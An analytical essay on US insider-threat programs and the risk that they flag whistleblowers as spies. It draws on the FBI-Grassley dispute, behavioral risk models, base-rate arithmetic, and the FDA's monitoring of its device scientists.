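The *Insider Threat Awareness Briefing* counts "other threatening, disruptive behavior" as workplace violence, along with deliberate force and threats. A manager could easily describe a heated objection in a meeting as disruptive. The Department of Defense requires its program to comply with whistleblower protections, but a coworker deciding whether to report a colleague will rarely know whether that colleague has made a protected disclosure, and often should not know.

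### The FBI and Senator Grassley

In December 2013, Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee and a longtime advocate for whistleblowers, asked the FBI for all of its insider-threat training materials. He wanted to know whether the training distinguished whistleblowers from threats. Two weeks later the bureau sent him two videos, *Betrayed* and *Game of Pawns*, which it had made with the government's counterintelligence office for about $111,000. His staff asked whether there were other materials. The FBI offered a briefing, and after some delay on the Senate side, the two sides met on April 4, 2014, but they gave different accounts of the meeting.

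In *Whistleblower Protections*, a speech to the Senate six days later, Grassley (2014) said the head of the FBI's insider-threat program had told the staff not to worry, because whistleblowers had to "register" to be protected and the program would then know to avoid them. Grassley had never heard of such a requirement, and he pointed out that confidentiality is sometimes a whistleblower's best protection. He said the FBI officials had not brought the training materials and walked out after ten minutes. They also walked out on the staff of Patrick Leahy, the committee's Democratic chairman.

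The FBI (2014) gave a different account of the meeting in an internal log, which it later released under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the log, the staff had asked only for a briefing on the insider-threat program. They opened by complaining that the videos did not distinguish insider threats from whistleblowers, then "badgered" the officials for statements about whistleblowing. The officials offered several times to give the agreed briefing, and left because of the staff's "bad faith". The entry is dated May 29, almost eight weeks after the meeting and well after Grassley's speech.

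FBI spokesman Paul Bresson denied that the bureau planned to register whistleblowers, according to the 2014 news report *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say*. The bureau attributed the clash to a misunderstanding about the nature of the briefing. Jason Foster, a Senate lawyer who was in the room, later told BuzzFeed News that the staff had been conducting oversight, not badgering anyone.

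Both sides agree that the FBI left after the staff pressed it about whistleblowers. The log contains no reference to registration, but it records one official's remark that, as far as he knew, the bureau suspends any insider-threat investigation of someone who turns out to be a whistleblower. Investigators can follow that rule only if they know who the whistleblower is, so an employee who had complained anonymously would have to give up anonymity to benefit from it. Grassley's objection therefore holds even if his staff misheard the word "register".

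Ten days after the meeting, Stephen Kelly, the FBI's head of congressional affairs, sent the staff a link to the information-security course that all FBI employees take. He wrote that he did not believe its insider-threat section mentioned whistleblowers or their protections.

The FBI formally defended itself in *Responses of the Federal Bureau of Investigation to Questions for the Record* (2015). It agreed with Grassley that leaking and whistleblowing are very different, but said its employees were not confused about this. Employees had to take separate training on protected disclosures every two years and the information-security course every year. Those who skipped either one risked discipline, and those who skipped the security course also lost access to FBI computer systems. When Grassley asked whether the bureau would issue guidance stating that the program must not target legitimate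 whistleblowers, the FBI repeated that its employees were not confused.

It offered no survey or test results to support this. Separate courses can work if employees connect them, but someone deciding whether to report a colleague will probably think first of the course on threats.

### The FBI's training slides

Grassley's spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the senator did not receive the most revealing material, 28 slides called "The Insider Threat: Don't Be a Victim", until the outlet sent him a copy. BuzzFeed News had obtained the slides through a records request that took three years. The same release includes an email in which a co-director of the National Insider Threat Task Force wrote that there was "no problem in sharing" an insider-threat slide deck.

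The slides do not mention whistleblowers. They divide threats into careless spills, leaks, espionage and sabotage, and list damage to reputation as a form of sabotage. Patricia Larsen reportedly made a similar point about reputation in the webinar that included the Drake slide, which suggests the idea was not hers alone.

Four slides cover when to report a colleague. According to one, if you wonder whether to report something, "then YES you should!" The FBI's list of "high risk" computer users includes people who are underperforming or facing discipline. A manager can put a whistleblower in that group by retaliating with a bad review.

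Some criticism of the slides goes too far. BuzzFeed News reported that one slide treats people who leak to the media as no different from a "traditional spy". But the slide on categories lists leaks and espionage separately, and another correctly notes that the legal duty to refer suspected espionage to the FBI does not cover media leaks. Much of the released material is also for companies, university researchers and background investigators. Still, federal law enforcement sources told BuzzFeed News that the bureau had rolled out its insider-threat training again early in Donald Trump's first term, in response to leaks about his administration.

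### Whether coworkers report what they notice

The available research suggests that employees report too little by the government's standards. Most of this research comes from the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which studies clearances and trustworthiness for the Pentagon. The center was already looking for ways to increase reporting in 2003, when it published Wood and Marshall-Mies's *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*.

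In a related study, the center asked security managers and focus groups why so many security-related behaviors go unreported, according to the summary on ODNI's *Personnel Security* page. Unclear rules were one possible cause. In *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*, Wood, Crawford and Lang compared the policies and orders on the subject to see where they overlapped and whether one superseded another. The page also describes a short list of serious behaviors to report that require "little or no speculation". A list like that is much safer for whistleblowers than the Education Department's, because coworkers report what they saw instead of what they suspect.

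The problem persisted in 2019. Experts interviewed by PERSEREC (2019) wanted clearer policy, more training based on realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Some thought the government did too little to hold people accountable for failing to report, which might contribute to underreporting. If they are right, the penalties that alarmed critics in 2013 are enforced less strictly than their wording suggests. The researchers also examined formal tools for assessing employees and concluded that these suited people in high-risk positions, not everyone with a clearance.

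*Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a guide from the Pentagon's information-technology agency, DISA, attributes missed warnings to a lack of training and an unwillingness to turn in coworkers.

This research relies mainly on interviews and focus groups, so it is better at explaining why employees don't report coworkers than at measuring how often they don't. It also doesn't establish whether more reports would catch more spies. In *The pull to do nothing would be strong*, Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025) call the literature on coworker reporting "sparse and unconvincing" and find little empirical evidence that organizations use such systems or benefit from them. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted from the start that combining profiling with coworker reporting would work (*Obama's Continuing War Against Leakers*).

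Some designers now focus on supervisors, who see more of an employee's behavior. MITRE's *Supervisors as a Security Sensor* describes "Insider Risk Personas", which behavioral scientists at the research nonprofit develop for specific jobs. The personas are meant to produce more and better reports without relying on a single profile of a dangerous employee. But whistleblowers accuse supervisors more often than anyone else, so this approach gives more influence to the people with the strongest motive to misuse it.

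### Grudges, prejudice and offers of help

Low reporting rates make it less likely that agencies are overwhelmed by accusations, but they do not make individual reports fair. When most employees stay silent, a larger share of the reports may come from people who dislike the colleague they are reporting. Knowingly making a false statement to federal officials can be a crime, but that does little to deter someone who resents a coworker and sincerely believes the worst about them. The hub may be unable to tell that resentment influenced the report.

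Prejudice can influence reports in the same way, especially when training emphasizes foreign contacts and travel. In 2012, after a trip to China, Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born hydrologist at the National Weather Service, asked a colleague at another agency for information about US dams. The colleague reported her to security. Federal agents arrested Chen in 2014, and prosecutors dropped all charges five months later. In 2022 the government agreed to pay her about $1.8 million. She was not a whistleblower, and the colleague's report predates the 2012 standards, but her case shows how much harm one coworker's suspicion can lead to. The National Weather Service is part of NOAA, whose staff had the "Treason 101" tutorial.

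Employees who fear being blamed and penalized later may report trivial things, and their colleagues may then hide their troubles and opinions. Ilana Greenstein, a former CIA officer, told Taylor and Landay that her orientation had taught her to be suspicious of unhappy coworkers. She predicted a workforce that follows the official line and does not speak up about wrongdoing. A Pentagon official compared the desired employee to the robotic wives in the film *The Stepford Wives*.

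Defenders reply that a report often leads to help. Another senior Pentagon official told the reporters that if lawyers, security staff and psychologists learn that someone has money problems or is struggling at work, that person's superiors can relieve the stress before it leads to theft, espionage or violence. Insider-threat programs do include mental-health specialists, which gives this claim some support. In a crisis like Alexis's, an early report might well have saved lives, including his own.

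The same report can lead to counseling or to a security investigation, and neither the reporter nor the employee controls which. An employee who could lose their clearance has reason to distrust an offer of counseling. Counseling is also the wrong response to a whistleblower whose stress comes from the fraud they have discovered. It may ease the stress, but someone still has to investigate the fraud.

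### Support as a complement to suspicion

In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Andrew Moore and colleagues at CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed relying less on suspicion. They called monitoring, restrictions and punishment "negative incentives", meant to force employees to act in the organization's interest, and warned that too much of this can make insider threats worse by making employees resentful. Positive incentives instead give employees reasons to want the organization to succeed.

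Moore and colleagues studied three conditions that such incentives might improve: how engaged people are in their jobs, how connected they feel to their coworkers, and how much they believe the organization values and supports them. They analyzed past insider incidents and surveyed organizations that run insider-risk programs. Support looked the most promising, because organizations where employees felt more supported tended to have less insider misconduct. The practical measures were ordinary good management, such as fair pay and promotion, open communication, and help with personal problems.

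The survey was small and exploratory, and a correlation cannot show that support prevented the misconduct. Organizations with fewer incidents may find it easier to treat their staff well. The CERT researchers recommended balancing the two kinds of incentives and still included monitoring and discipline. Kind treatment may not deter a committed spy or someone who is being blackmailed.

The most useful support for potential whistleblowers is a complaint process that works. Employees who expect their managers to fix a problem have less reason to take it to a reporter, and coworkers who trust the process have less reason to see a complaint as disloyal. But if managers judge this support by how content the staff seem, they might treat an employee who reports fraud as a morale problem, even when the complaint is true and the organization has treated that employee well.

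## Whether warning signs separate whistleblowers from spies

Insider-threat teams get warning signs from coworkers, personnel offices and computer logs. A sign helps them find spies only if spies show it more often than other employees do. To separate spies from whistleblowers, it must also be more common among spies than among people gathering evidence of wrongdoing. The designers of the main prediction models worked on the first comparison and paid little attention to the second.

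### The official warning signs

Agencies use different lists of warning signs. In a July 2013 article on the program's use of behavioral profiling, still online as Truthout's *Obama's Plan to Crack Down on Whistleblowers Leaked*, McClatchy reported that most agencies had adopted the traditional red flags for espionage: money trouble, sudden or unexplained wealth, unexplained foreign travel, unusual working hours and disregard for security practices. Researchers named two more, both visible in computer records: opening information that the job doesn't require and copying files to removable drives against the rules.

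Some lists went further, including an FBI guide for private security staff and managers that warned of "a desire to help the 'underdog' or a particular cause". That description fits many whistleblowers better than it fits most spies.

The National Insider Threat Task Force tells agencies to tailor their indicators to their own circumstances. The personnel records it considers useful include complaints about lateness, wage garnishments, and records of mental health and substance abuse. The computer events it lists include printing, downloading to a local device and using special access privileges after hours.

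The table compares the main signs with what a person gathering evidence of wrongdoing might do.

| Warning sign | Possible link to spying | Does it also fit someone gathering evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance against the employer | A resentful employee may be easier to recruit | Yes, especially if managers have dismissed a complaint |
| Unusual hours | Fewer people are around to notice | Yes, for the same reason |
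| Access beyond the job | A foreign service may want material from other offices | Often, because the proof may be in another office's files |
| Heavy printing or copying | The spy has to get the material out | Yes, because a complaint without documents is easy to dismiss |
| Conflict with supervisors or a bad review | Either may feed a wish for revenge | Yes, and retaliation can cause both |
| Devotion to a cause | Some spies act from conviction | Yes |
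| Money trouble | The employee has a reason to sell secrets | Not usually, though losing a job or hiring a lawyer can cause it |
| Sudden wealth | Someone may be paying for secrets | No |
| Foreign contacts or travel | The employee may be meeting a handler | Rarely, unless the wrongdoing happened abroad |

The warning signs that whistleblowers and spies share mostly concern conduct at work. Money and foreign contacts separate the two groups better, but still imperfectly. Many loyal employees, such as the hydrologist Sherry Chen, have relatives abroad, and a spy who acts from conviction may never become rich. Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, spied for Cuba mainly because she opposed US policy.

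### The critical-path model

An analyst can't tell from a list of warning signs how much each one matters or what to make of several at once. Shaw and Sellers offered an answer in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in 2015 in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. They treated a hostile act as the end of a path with four kinds of factors along it.

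Employees arrive with predispositions such as psychiatric problems, poor social skills, past rule-breaking or risky contacts. Stressors such as a death in the family, a bad review or debt then put pressure on these weaknesses. Next, the employees show concerning behaviors that others can see, including arguments, security violations and unreported travel. Finally, the organization ignores the problem or responds so harshly that it makes things worse.

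Shaw and Sellers argued that risk rises as these factors accumulate, roughly in that order. They also wrote that very few employees show all of them, and that a good intervention can take a person off the path. They suggested that analysts might assign points to each factor, though the article gives no values, and compare the total with known cases. Investigators could use the result to decide whom to look at first.

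Shaw and Sellers applied the method to Benedict Arnold, the American general who changed sides in 1780, to Chelsea Manning, and to Aaron Alexis, the Navy Yard gunman. These cases don't test the method, because Shaw and Sellers knew how each one ended before they sorted the facts into categories. They acknowledged that the science was still in its infancy and that its ability to predict harmful acts was "not well established".

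The Manning case does show how the approach could be useful without predicting anything. The Army ignored her supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and a psychological recommendation against deploying her. After a violent episode and a demotion, it took away her weapon but let her keep her access to classified networks, which was clearly a mistake even without a risk score.

The same case shows how broad the categories can be. Shaw and Sellers listed "gender identity disorder" among Manning's predispositions, a diagnosis that American psychiatrists had replaced in 2013. When they discussed travel history as a risk, they mentioned the summers Ana Montes spent with her family in Puerto Rico, a U.S. territory, and her father's support for its independence.

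A whistleblower can move along the path without intending harm, and retaliation could create much of the evidence against them. Suppose an auditor reports a fraud and then receives a bad review, which is a professional stressor. She argues with her supervisor and threatens to sue, which looks like concerning behavior. Shaw and Sellers cited a threat to sue a supervisor as one of Jonathan Pollard's warning signs. If managers keep ignoring the fraud, the auditor may become more disgruntled, which would raise her score again.

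The fourth factor could also work in her favor, because it directs attention to the employer's conduct. Shaw and Sellers warned that aggressive investigations can provoke the harm they are meant to prevent. They described a former chief information officer who hacked his old employer and blamed the humiliating way security staff had treated him. A team that took this warning seriously would check whether managers had mishandled a valid complaint before treating the complainant as the problem.

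Practitioners and researchers have worked on the model for about 20 years, according to *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*. In a pilot comparison by the model's developers, average scores were 14.8 for employees known to be good, 27.0 for people referred for investigation, and 51.7 for known offenders. This is encouraging, but investigators usually learn far more about a convicted spy's life than about an ordinary employee's, so an offender's file contains more to score. The pilot also had no separate group of whistleblowers.

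### A score from twelve indicators

*Identifying at-Risk Employees* (Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues, 2010) describes a working model built at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center. The model uses 12 behaviors that a manager could observe and record. Five count most: disgruntlement, disregard for authority, disengagement, difficulty accepting criticism, and trouble managing anger. The others include stress, poor performance, confrontational behavior and absenteeism.

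The model is a Bayesian network, which calculates how likely something is from several pieces of uncertain evidence. The team first needed to know how common each behavior was. Human resources specialists gave probabilities that were too high, so the team instead asked them how many cases they would expect each year among about 4,000 employees. Their estimates came to about 100 severely disgruntled employees and 400 severely self-centered ones.

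The specialists then judged how much concern each behavior should raise on its own. They gave disgruntlement the highest weight, 0.40, followed by disregard for authority at 0.34. They gave self-centeredness only 0.18, partly because an employer could hardly monitor the tenth of its staff who show it.

Twelve indicators, each present or absent, can combine in 4,096 ways, too many for anyone to rate. The team wrote 110 scenarios, each with up to five indicators, and asked the specialists to rate the risk in each. Software used these ratings to estimate ratings for the remaining combinations.

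The first test compared the model's scores on 61 cases with those of the two specialists who had helped build it. The scores matched closely, with an R² of 0.92. (R² is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for, and 1 is a perfect match.) A close match was likely because the model had learned from the same two people.

In a harder test, ten other staff members at the laboratory sorted 24 invented employees by level of concern. The team trained the network on nine people's ratings, tested it on the tenth person's, and repeated this until each had served as the test. The network's R² fell to 0.598. Counting the indicators did much worse, at 0.253, so the weights were useful. But a linear formula did almost as well as the network, at 0.592.

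The raters sometimes disagreed sharply. One invented employee was withdrawn and under stress but had nothing else wrong. Two raters gave this person scores of 1 and 2, while two others gave 73 and 74, on a scale that reached the nineties.

These tests show that software can imitate the judgment of human resources staff, but not that the judgment is right, because the 24 employees were fictional. Greitzer and colleagues acknowledged this and called for a study that would record the indicators for several years without using them, then compare the model's predictions with what employees did. Such a study would be hard to run because the employer could not act on worrying signs, and even a large agency might see no spies in that time.

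Later work didn't fill this gap. Greitzer, Kangas and colleagues (2013), in *Psychosocial Modeling of Insider Threat Risk*, again compared their models with the judgments of human resources staff and managers, and added a method that infers personality from the words people use in email. Axelrad, Sticha and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Network Model for Predicting Insider Threats*, surveyed ordinary participants to measure the variables in their model. Such a survey can show how stress and job attitudes are related, but not which participants would betray an employer.

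The 2010 model could also flag whistleblowers. Cases with at least one of the five strongest indicators scored clearly higher than cases with none, and the designers suggested that this gap might be a natural threshold for monitoring someone more closely. Disgruntlement is one of the five, so it alone would be enough to meet that threshold. An employee who keeps pressing a complaint after a manager rejects it could easily appear disgruntled, defensive and disrespectful of authority.

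The specialists' own estimates imply that such a threshold would flag many employees. If the five indicators occur independently, about 20% of employees would show at least one in a year, or roughly 800 in a workforce of 4,000. Even if the indicators overlap as much as possible, the number would be 300. The designers did propose limits. Managers would enter only behavior that gravely concerned them, and the score would inform a decision but would not be the sole basis for punishment.

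### Disgruntlement among known offenders

The human resources staff had some support for their emphasis on disgruntlement. *Unauthorized Disclosure* (Sims, 2015), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reviewed 11 people who had disclosed classified information since the 1980s, from paid spies such as Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen to Manning and Edward Snowden. The most common trait was being a disgruntled employee, which Sims found in ten of the 11. A large ego and high intelligence came second, with eight.

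The category is broader than its label because it combines ideology, disillusionment and loyalty. It covers both Snowden's belief that the government was violating the Constitution and Pollard's feeling that he faced discrimination as a Jew. Only Snowden's grievance concerned government conduct that the public might want to know about.

Hindsight also affected the coding. Sims counted Snowden's dismissal by his employer, Booz Allen Hamilton, as a security concern, and argued that taking such concerns more seriously could have prevented many disclosures. But the firm fired him in June 2013 because of the disclosure, after he had publicly identified himself as the source, so the dismissal could not have been a warning sign.

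A study of known offenders cannot show that a trait predicts offending, even with perfect coding, because it doesn't measure how common the trait is among other employees. If half of all employees are disgruntled, a rate of ten in 11 among offenders is less than twice the normal rate and barely narrows the search. If one employee in 100 is disgruntled, the rate among offenders is about 91 times as high, and the trait is a strong clue. Sims had no comparison group, so her figures fit either case.

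The same gap affects a statistic in Shaw and Sellers from a 2010 study. Of the insiders who gave secrets to a foreign government, 92% had first experienced at least one negative event at work, such as a bad review or a conflict with a colleague. Most people who have worked somewhere for several years could probably name such an event.

Sims acknowledged that millions of employees with access to secrets go through similar crises without disclosing anything. She also reported a Defense Department trial in which automated checks on 3,370 Army service members, civilian employees and contractors found unreported derogatory information about 21.7% of them. About 3% had problems serious enough for the department to suspend or revoke their clearances.

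Studies of offenders also leave out spies who were never caught, who may have been calmer and more careful. And those who were caught don't all resemble each other. Project Slammer, a government study of imprisoned spies, found two nearly opposite personality types among 30 offenders, one manipulative and domineering, the other passive and easily led.

### Whether whistleblowers are disgruntled

Research on federal whistleblowers describes a different kind of employee. In *Whistle Blowers in the Federal Civil Service* (1998), Gene Brewer and Sally Coleman Selden used a government survey to compare employees who had reported wrongdoing with others who had seen it and stayed silent. The whistleblowers were more committed to their jobs, more satisfied with them and more concerned with the public interest, and they reported better performance.

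The survey relied on people's descriptions of themselves, and people who have reported wrongdoing have reason to describe their motives favorably. It also covered the civil service as a whole, so its findings may not hold for intelligence agencies, where speaking up carries greater risks. Still, the survey is evidence against the assumption that whistleblowers are mostly poor employees with a grudge.

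A committed employee can also become disgruntled. Someone who cares about an agency's work may be especially angry to find fraud in it, and angrier still if they report it and nobody acts. This person will look like a model employee in an early survey, but a security team may see a classic insider threat a year later, after a bad review and several arguments.

A model that records only whether an employee is disgruntled treats anger over a missed promotion the same as anger over a concealed safety defect. Asking what the grievance is about would help a reviewer tell the two apart, but it is risky because the answer may reveal a confidential complaint.

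### The experts' doubts in 2013

Several specialists doubted the approach from the start. Stephen Fienberg, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the most detailed objection in McClatchy's July 2013 report, republished by Truthout. He had served on a National Research Council committee that studied ways to detect terrorists. In 2008 the committee found no scientific consensus that any form of behavioral surveillance was ready for use. Fienberg said that predicting future leakers seemed "even more speculative" and compared it to finding a needle in a haystack.

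The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security had spent tens of millions of dollars on research over several decades, but they still had no list of behaviors that could definitively identify the few workers who would break national security laws. Deanna Caputo, a behavioral psychologist at MITRE who worked on insider threats for the government, said that researchers had found no "silver bullets" and had no really good profile of an employee who turns bad.

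That is a demanding standard, since a list can help investigators decide where to look even if it doesn't definitively identify anyone. Thomas Fingar, a former head of intelligence at the State Department, made the more practical objection that professional spy-hunters take years to learn their craft, while coworkers are amateurs. He wanted employees to notice each other's troubles so they could suggest counseling, not report a security risk.

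McClatchy also pointed to the Transportation Security Administration, which had spent $878 million on a program to spot terrorists in airports by their behavior. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the agency could not show the program was cost-effective or screened passengers objectively. Like the insider threat program, it adopted behavioral signs before anyone had shown that they worked. The comparison is imperfect, because an airport officer watches a stranger for a few minutes, while a supervisor may know an employee for years.

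Officials said critics had misunderstood the purpose of the signs. Gene Barlow, a spokesman for the government's counterintelligence office, said the policy did not require employees to report behavioral indicators and only taught them what might suggest improper activity. He gave the example of someone who repeatedly reads classified documents they shouldn't and seems nervous when a colleague notices. Larry Gillis, an Army counterintelligence official, agreed that identifying a threat took more than a list of signs, but he still advised soldiers to report when in doubt and let investigators rule out false alarms.

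It is reasonable to report the behavior in Barlow's example, but a whistleblower reading another office's files to confirm a fraud would probably look nervous too.

### An illustrative base-rate calculation

Fienberg's haystack problem comes from the base rate, which is the share of the workforce who are spies. The figures below are based on a hypothetical workforce of 1,000,000 people and a system that is very good at noticing spies.

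| Group | People | Share flagged | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Employees who report wrongdoing | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Everyone else | 989,990 | 1% | About 9,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | About 10,409 |

The chance that a flagged person is a spy follows from Bayes' rule:

Chance of being a spy = flagged spies ÷ (flagged spies + flagged whistleblowers + other people flagged)

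With these numbers, only 9 of the 10,409 people flagged are spies, or about 0.09%. The other 10,400 are false positives, people wrongly flagged as threats, and 500 of them are whistleblowers.

The 5% rate reflects the assumption that gathering evidence looks suspicious. If whistleblowers behaved exactly like everyone else, the system would flag 1% of them, or 100. Better behavioral signs could therefore spare up to 400 of the 500 flagged whistleblowers. The other 100 would still outnumber the flagged spies by 11 to one, because reporting wrongdoing is so much more common than spying. Sparing those 100 as well would require a lower error rate for the whole workforce.

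A lower error rate helps, but spies are so rare that they would still be a small share of the people flagged. If the system made only a tenth as many mistakes about innocent people, it would flag about 1,049 employees, including 50 whistleblowers, and fewer than one in 100 of those flagged would be a spy.

### What several signs add

Defenders reply that a flag only starts the hub's review. Reviewers may quickly clear someone using personnel records, for example if a new assignment explains a sudden interest in unfamiliar files. The National Insider Threat Task Force says that more advanced programs also use statistics to refine their alerts and drop ineffective ones. Defenders rely most on the task force's point that several signs together mean more than a single sign.

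The arithmetic supports this argument. Suppose, in the same illustration, that reviewers also look for a second sign, which 90% of the flagged spies and only 1% of the other flagged people show. About eight spies would remain, along with five whistleblowers and 99 other employees. Roughly one in 14 of them would be a spy, and the group would be small enough for investigators to examine carefully.

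But this result depends on the second sign being unrelated to the first. For a whistleblower, several signs may have the same cause. Someone documenting a fraud may stay late, open unfamiliar files, print them and quarrel with a supervisor, all in the same month. If half of the flagged whistleblowers show the second sign for this reason, 250 of them remain, and their share of the people under suspicion rises from about 5% to 70%. Adding signs would then clear most ordinary employees and leave mainly whistleblowers.

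Reviewers could avoid this by choosing a second sign that fits spying but not evidence-gathering, such as unexplained wealth. If half of the flagged spies and 0.5% of everyone else flagged show it, four or five spies remain, along with two or three whistleblowers and about 50 other employees. Far fewer whistleblowers would remain flagged under this rule, but reviewers would dismiss about half of the flagged spies, including any who, like Montes, did not spy for money.

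## Computer monitoring and confidential complaints

User activity monitoring software records what a person does on a computer or network and raises alerts. It gives an insider threat hub many of the signs that whistleblowers share with spies, such as heavy printing and opening unfamiliar files. It can cause false alarms, and it can also copy a complaint that the law allows an employee to make in confidence, even if nobody suspects the employee of anything.

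### What the software records and who sees it

According to the National Insider Threat Task Force's 2017 guide, agencies must have user activity monitoring tools on all classified networks that can log keystrokes, capture the full content of applications such as email and chat, take pictures of the screen, copy files as people use them, and raise alerts. An ordinary audit log might show that someone printed a document at 7 p.m. User activity monitoring can also show the document and what the person typed before printing it.

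Alerts come from triggers, which are rules that program staff write in advance. A trigger might produce an alert when someone copies many files to a removable drive at night. An analyst then reviews the captured activity, which some agencies can watch almost live as video, and tries to work out whether it has an innocent explanation.

The task force advises agencies to classify their monitoring plans and keep the details from everyone outside the program, particularly the technical staff who install the software, because those staff have unusually broad access. Secrecy makes sense as a defense against spies, but it also means that employees can't find out whether writing to an inspector general would set off an alert.

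Only authorized staff may see monitoring results, and most agencies make them sign nondisclosure agreements. But many agencies use classified networks that another agency runs. That agency does the monitoring and passes on what it finds, so people at two agencies may see an employee's messages.

Some agencies have extended the monitoring software to unclassified networks. The standards don't require this, but the consent that cleared employees sign already covers it, and an employee who wants to keep a clearance has little choice but to agree. Log-in banners repeat that users have no expectation of privacy. Monitoring unclassified networks matters to whistleblowers because most complaints about ordinary waste or favoritism contain nothing classified, so an employee would naturally write them on an unclassified system.

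### Personnel files and inspector general files

Analysts use other records to interpret an alert. The standards call for regular, timely and, if possible, electronic access to personnel files. According to the task force, performance reviews and disciplinary records can help identify "unmet employee expectations". Programs may later add outside data such as border crossings, credit reports and some social media.

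Inspector general files have more protection, because the program's senior official may have to request them individually. The Inspector General Act of 1978 also forbids an inspector general from identifying a complainant without the complainant's consent, unless disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation.

Two practices in the 2017 guide could weaken this barrier. Some programs designate a higher-level official to make the final decision if an inspector general refuses to release information. Most programs also keep reviewing how useful sensitive records are, and if one type proves particularly useful, the offices discuss regular access to it. Neither practice can override the 1978 act, but a program that is refused a file on a named employee may reasonably guess that the file exists.

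### One complaint from keyboard to watchdog

Suppose a contracts officer discovers that her director is steering work to a friend's company. She decides to tell the inspector general in confidence. Her agency monitors its classified and unclassified networks, and her complaint could expose her at seven points.

1. She opens invoices from projects she doesn't work on and prints them. The software logs this, and a trigger may raise an alert before she has written a word.
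2. She drafts the complaint. Keystroke logs and screen captures can preserve her name, the director's name and any sentences she deletes.
3. She attaches the invoices. The software may keep its own copies, which the inspector general doesn't control.
4. She sends the message. The recipient's address alone tells an analyst that she has contacted the watchdog.
5. An analyst investigates the printing alert, looks through that afternoon's screen captures for an explanation, and finds the complaint.
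6. The hub asks personnel staff or her managers about her. If the question reaches the director, he may guess why she needed the invoices.
7. The inspector general's staff reply to her and perhaps brief Congress. If software monitors their computers too, it creates a second set of records about her case.

The carve-out would probably not help the contracts officer, because nobody set out to find a protected disclosure. The analyst reasonably followed up an alert. The same records could help her by proving that she sent the invoices only to someone entitled to receive them, but to use that proof she would have to reveal her complaint to the program.

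### The Food and Drug Administration's monitoring of five scientists

The best-documented case of software capturing complaints comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), outside the national insider-threat program. The monitoring began in April 2010, about a year and a half before Obama's order, and managers were looking for leaks of companies' confidential information, not classified secrets. They monitored selected individuals rather than a whole network. But the software had many of the capabilities the national program now requires.

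The dispute began in 2007, according to *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), a joint House Oversight and Senate Judiciary committee staff report for Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Grassley. Scientists who reviewed medical devices complained that the agency was letting unsafe products for detecting breast and colon cancer onto the market without enough testing. They also said they feared retaliation for writing negative reviews. They took their concerns to Congress, the Office of Special Counsel, the health department's inspector general and, in January 2009, President-elect Obama's transition team.

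Internal documents also reached the press. In March 2010 The New York Times reported that FDA managers had tried to approve a General Electric application to use CT scans for colon cancer screening, over the scientists' repeated objections. The company's lawyers complained to the FDA on April 16 about the breach of confidentiality. Six days later a contractor installed the monitoring program Spector 360 on the laptop of Robert Smith, a medical officer quoted in the article. By the end of June the FDA was monitoring four of his colleagues as well.

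Spector took a screenshot every five seconds and logged every keystroke, including passwords. The contractors used a second tool, EnCase, to copy the contents of computers and of personal thumb drives plugged into them. They recovered files that one owner had deleted from a thumb drive before connecting it.

According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), the initial instructions fit on one page. The contractors were to look for the word "colonography", for the letter K followed by numbers (the FDA's label for a type of device application), and for signs that Smith was ghostwriting reports for six named colleagues. Spector couldn't limit its screen captures to those subjects, so the contractors had to sort through tens of thousands of images by hand.

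The FDA obtained the scientists' messages to Congress, including some to Grassley's staff, and their correspondence with personal lawyers. It also captured draft complaints to the Office of Special Counsel, with editing notes in the margins. An interim report in June 2010 listed a member of Congress and congressional aides as "ancillary" subjects.

No one running the operation had received legal guidance on what to leave out. Ruth McKee, the manager who supplied the search terms, told the committee staff that she "thought monitoring was fair game". Jeffrey Shuren, who headed the FDA's device center, said narrowing the monitoring after it had captured messages to Congress "just didn't dawn on me".

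The FDA acted on what it found. It put Smith on leave in July 2010 and let his appointment expire that month. It did not renew a second scientist's appointment, and a third, an officer in the Public Health Service's Commissioned Corps, lost his commission in 2011. It gave a fourth scientist notice of removal but later rehired her temporarily. The fifth still worked at the agency in 2014.

In May 2012 a contractor converting the records for printing put about 80,000 pages on a public website for six days. The National Whistleblowers Center, an advocacy group, found them through a Google search. The scientists' confidential complaints were now available to anyone, including the managers they had accused.

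### What the investigations concluded

The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the FDA had good reason to worry about leaks and that its log-on banner had told employees they had no right to privacy. It found no evidence that anyone had specifically targeted messages to Congress, which Spector had captured along with everything else. The inspector general criticized the FDA for choosing such intrusive tools without first asking its lawyers what limits applied to government searches or whether the scientists were protected whistleblowers. The scientists had sued, and the inspector general left it to the court to decide whether the monitoring was legal.

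Issa and Grassley's staff reached a harsher conclusion in the same month, calling the surveillance unlawful to the extent that it covered communications with Congress and the Office of Special Counsel. They also pointed out that managers had tried to trace a past leak by monitoring future activity, and had never identified the newspapers' source. One contractor testified that his firm could have searched old messages on the FDA's email servers but, as far as he knew, had not.

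According to the inspector general's report, the contractors' team leader said that people who send data out usually use personal web-based email, which leaves few traces to search afterward. That partly explains the use of software that records new activity, but the FDA could still have tried the less intrusive search first.

The monitoring turned up evidence of other disclosures, and managers concluded that scientists had sent confidential commercial information to a former FDA colleague. In 2011 the center wrote to several companies to apologize for an employee's unauthorized disclosures. The HHS inspector general had declined to investigate in May 2010, citing a lack of evidence of a crime. His office opened a case after the FDA sent new material, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute. At a hearing in 2014, House Democrats defended the surveillance by citing the inspector general's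 findings, according to AP's *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014).

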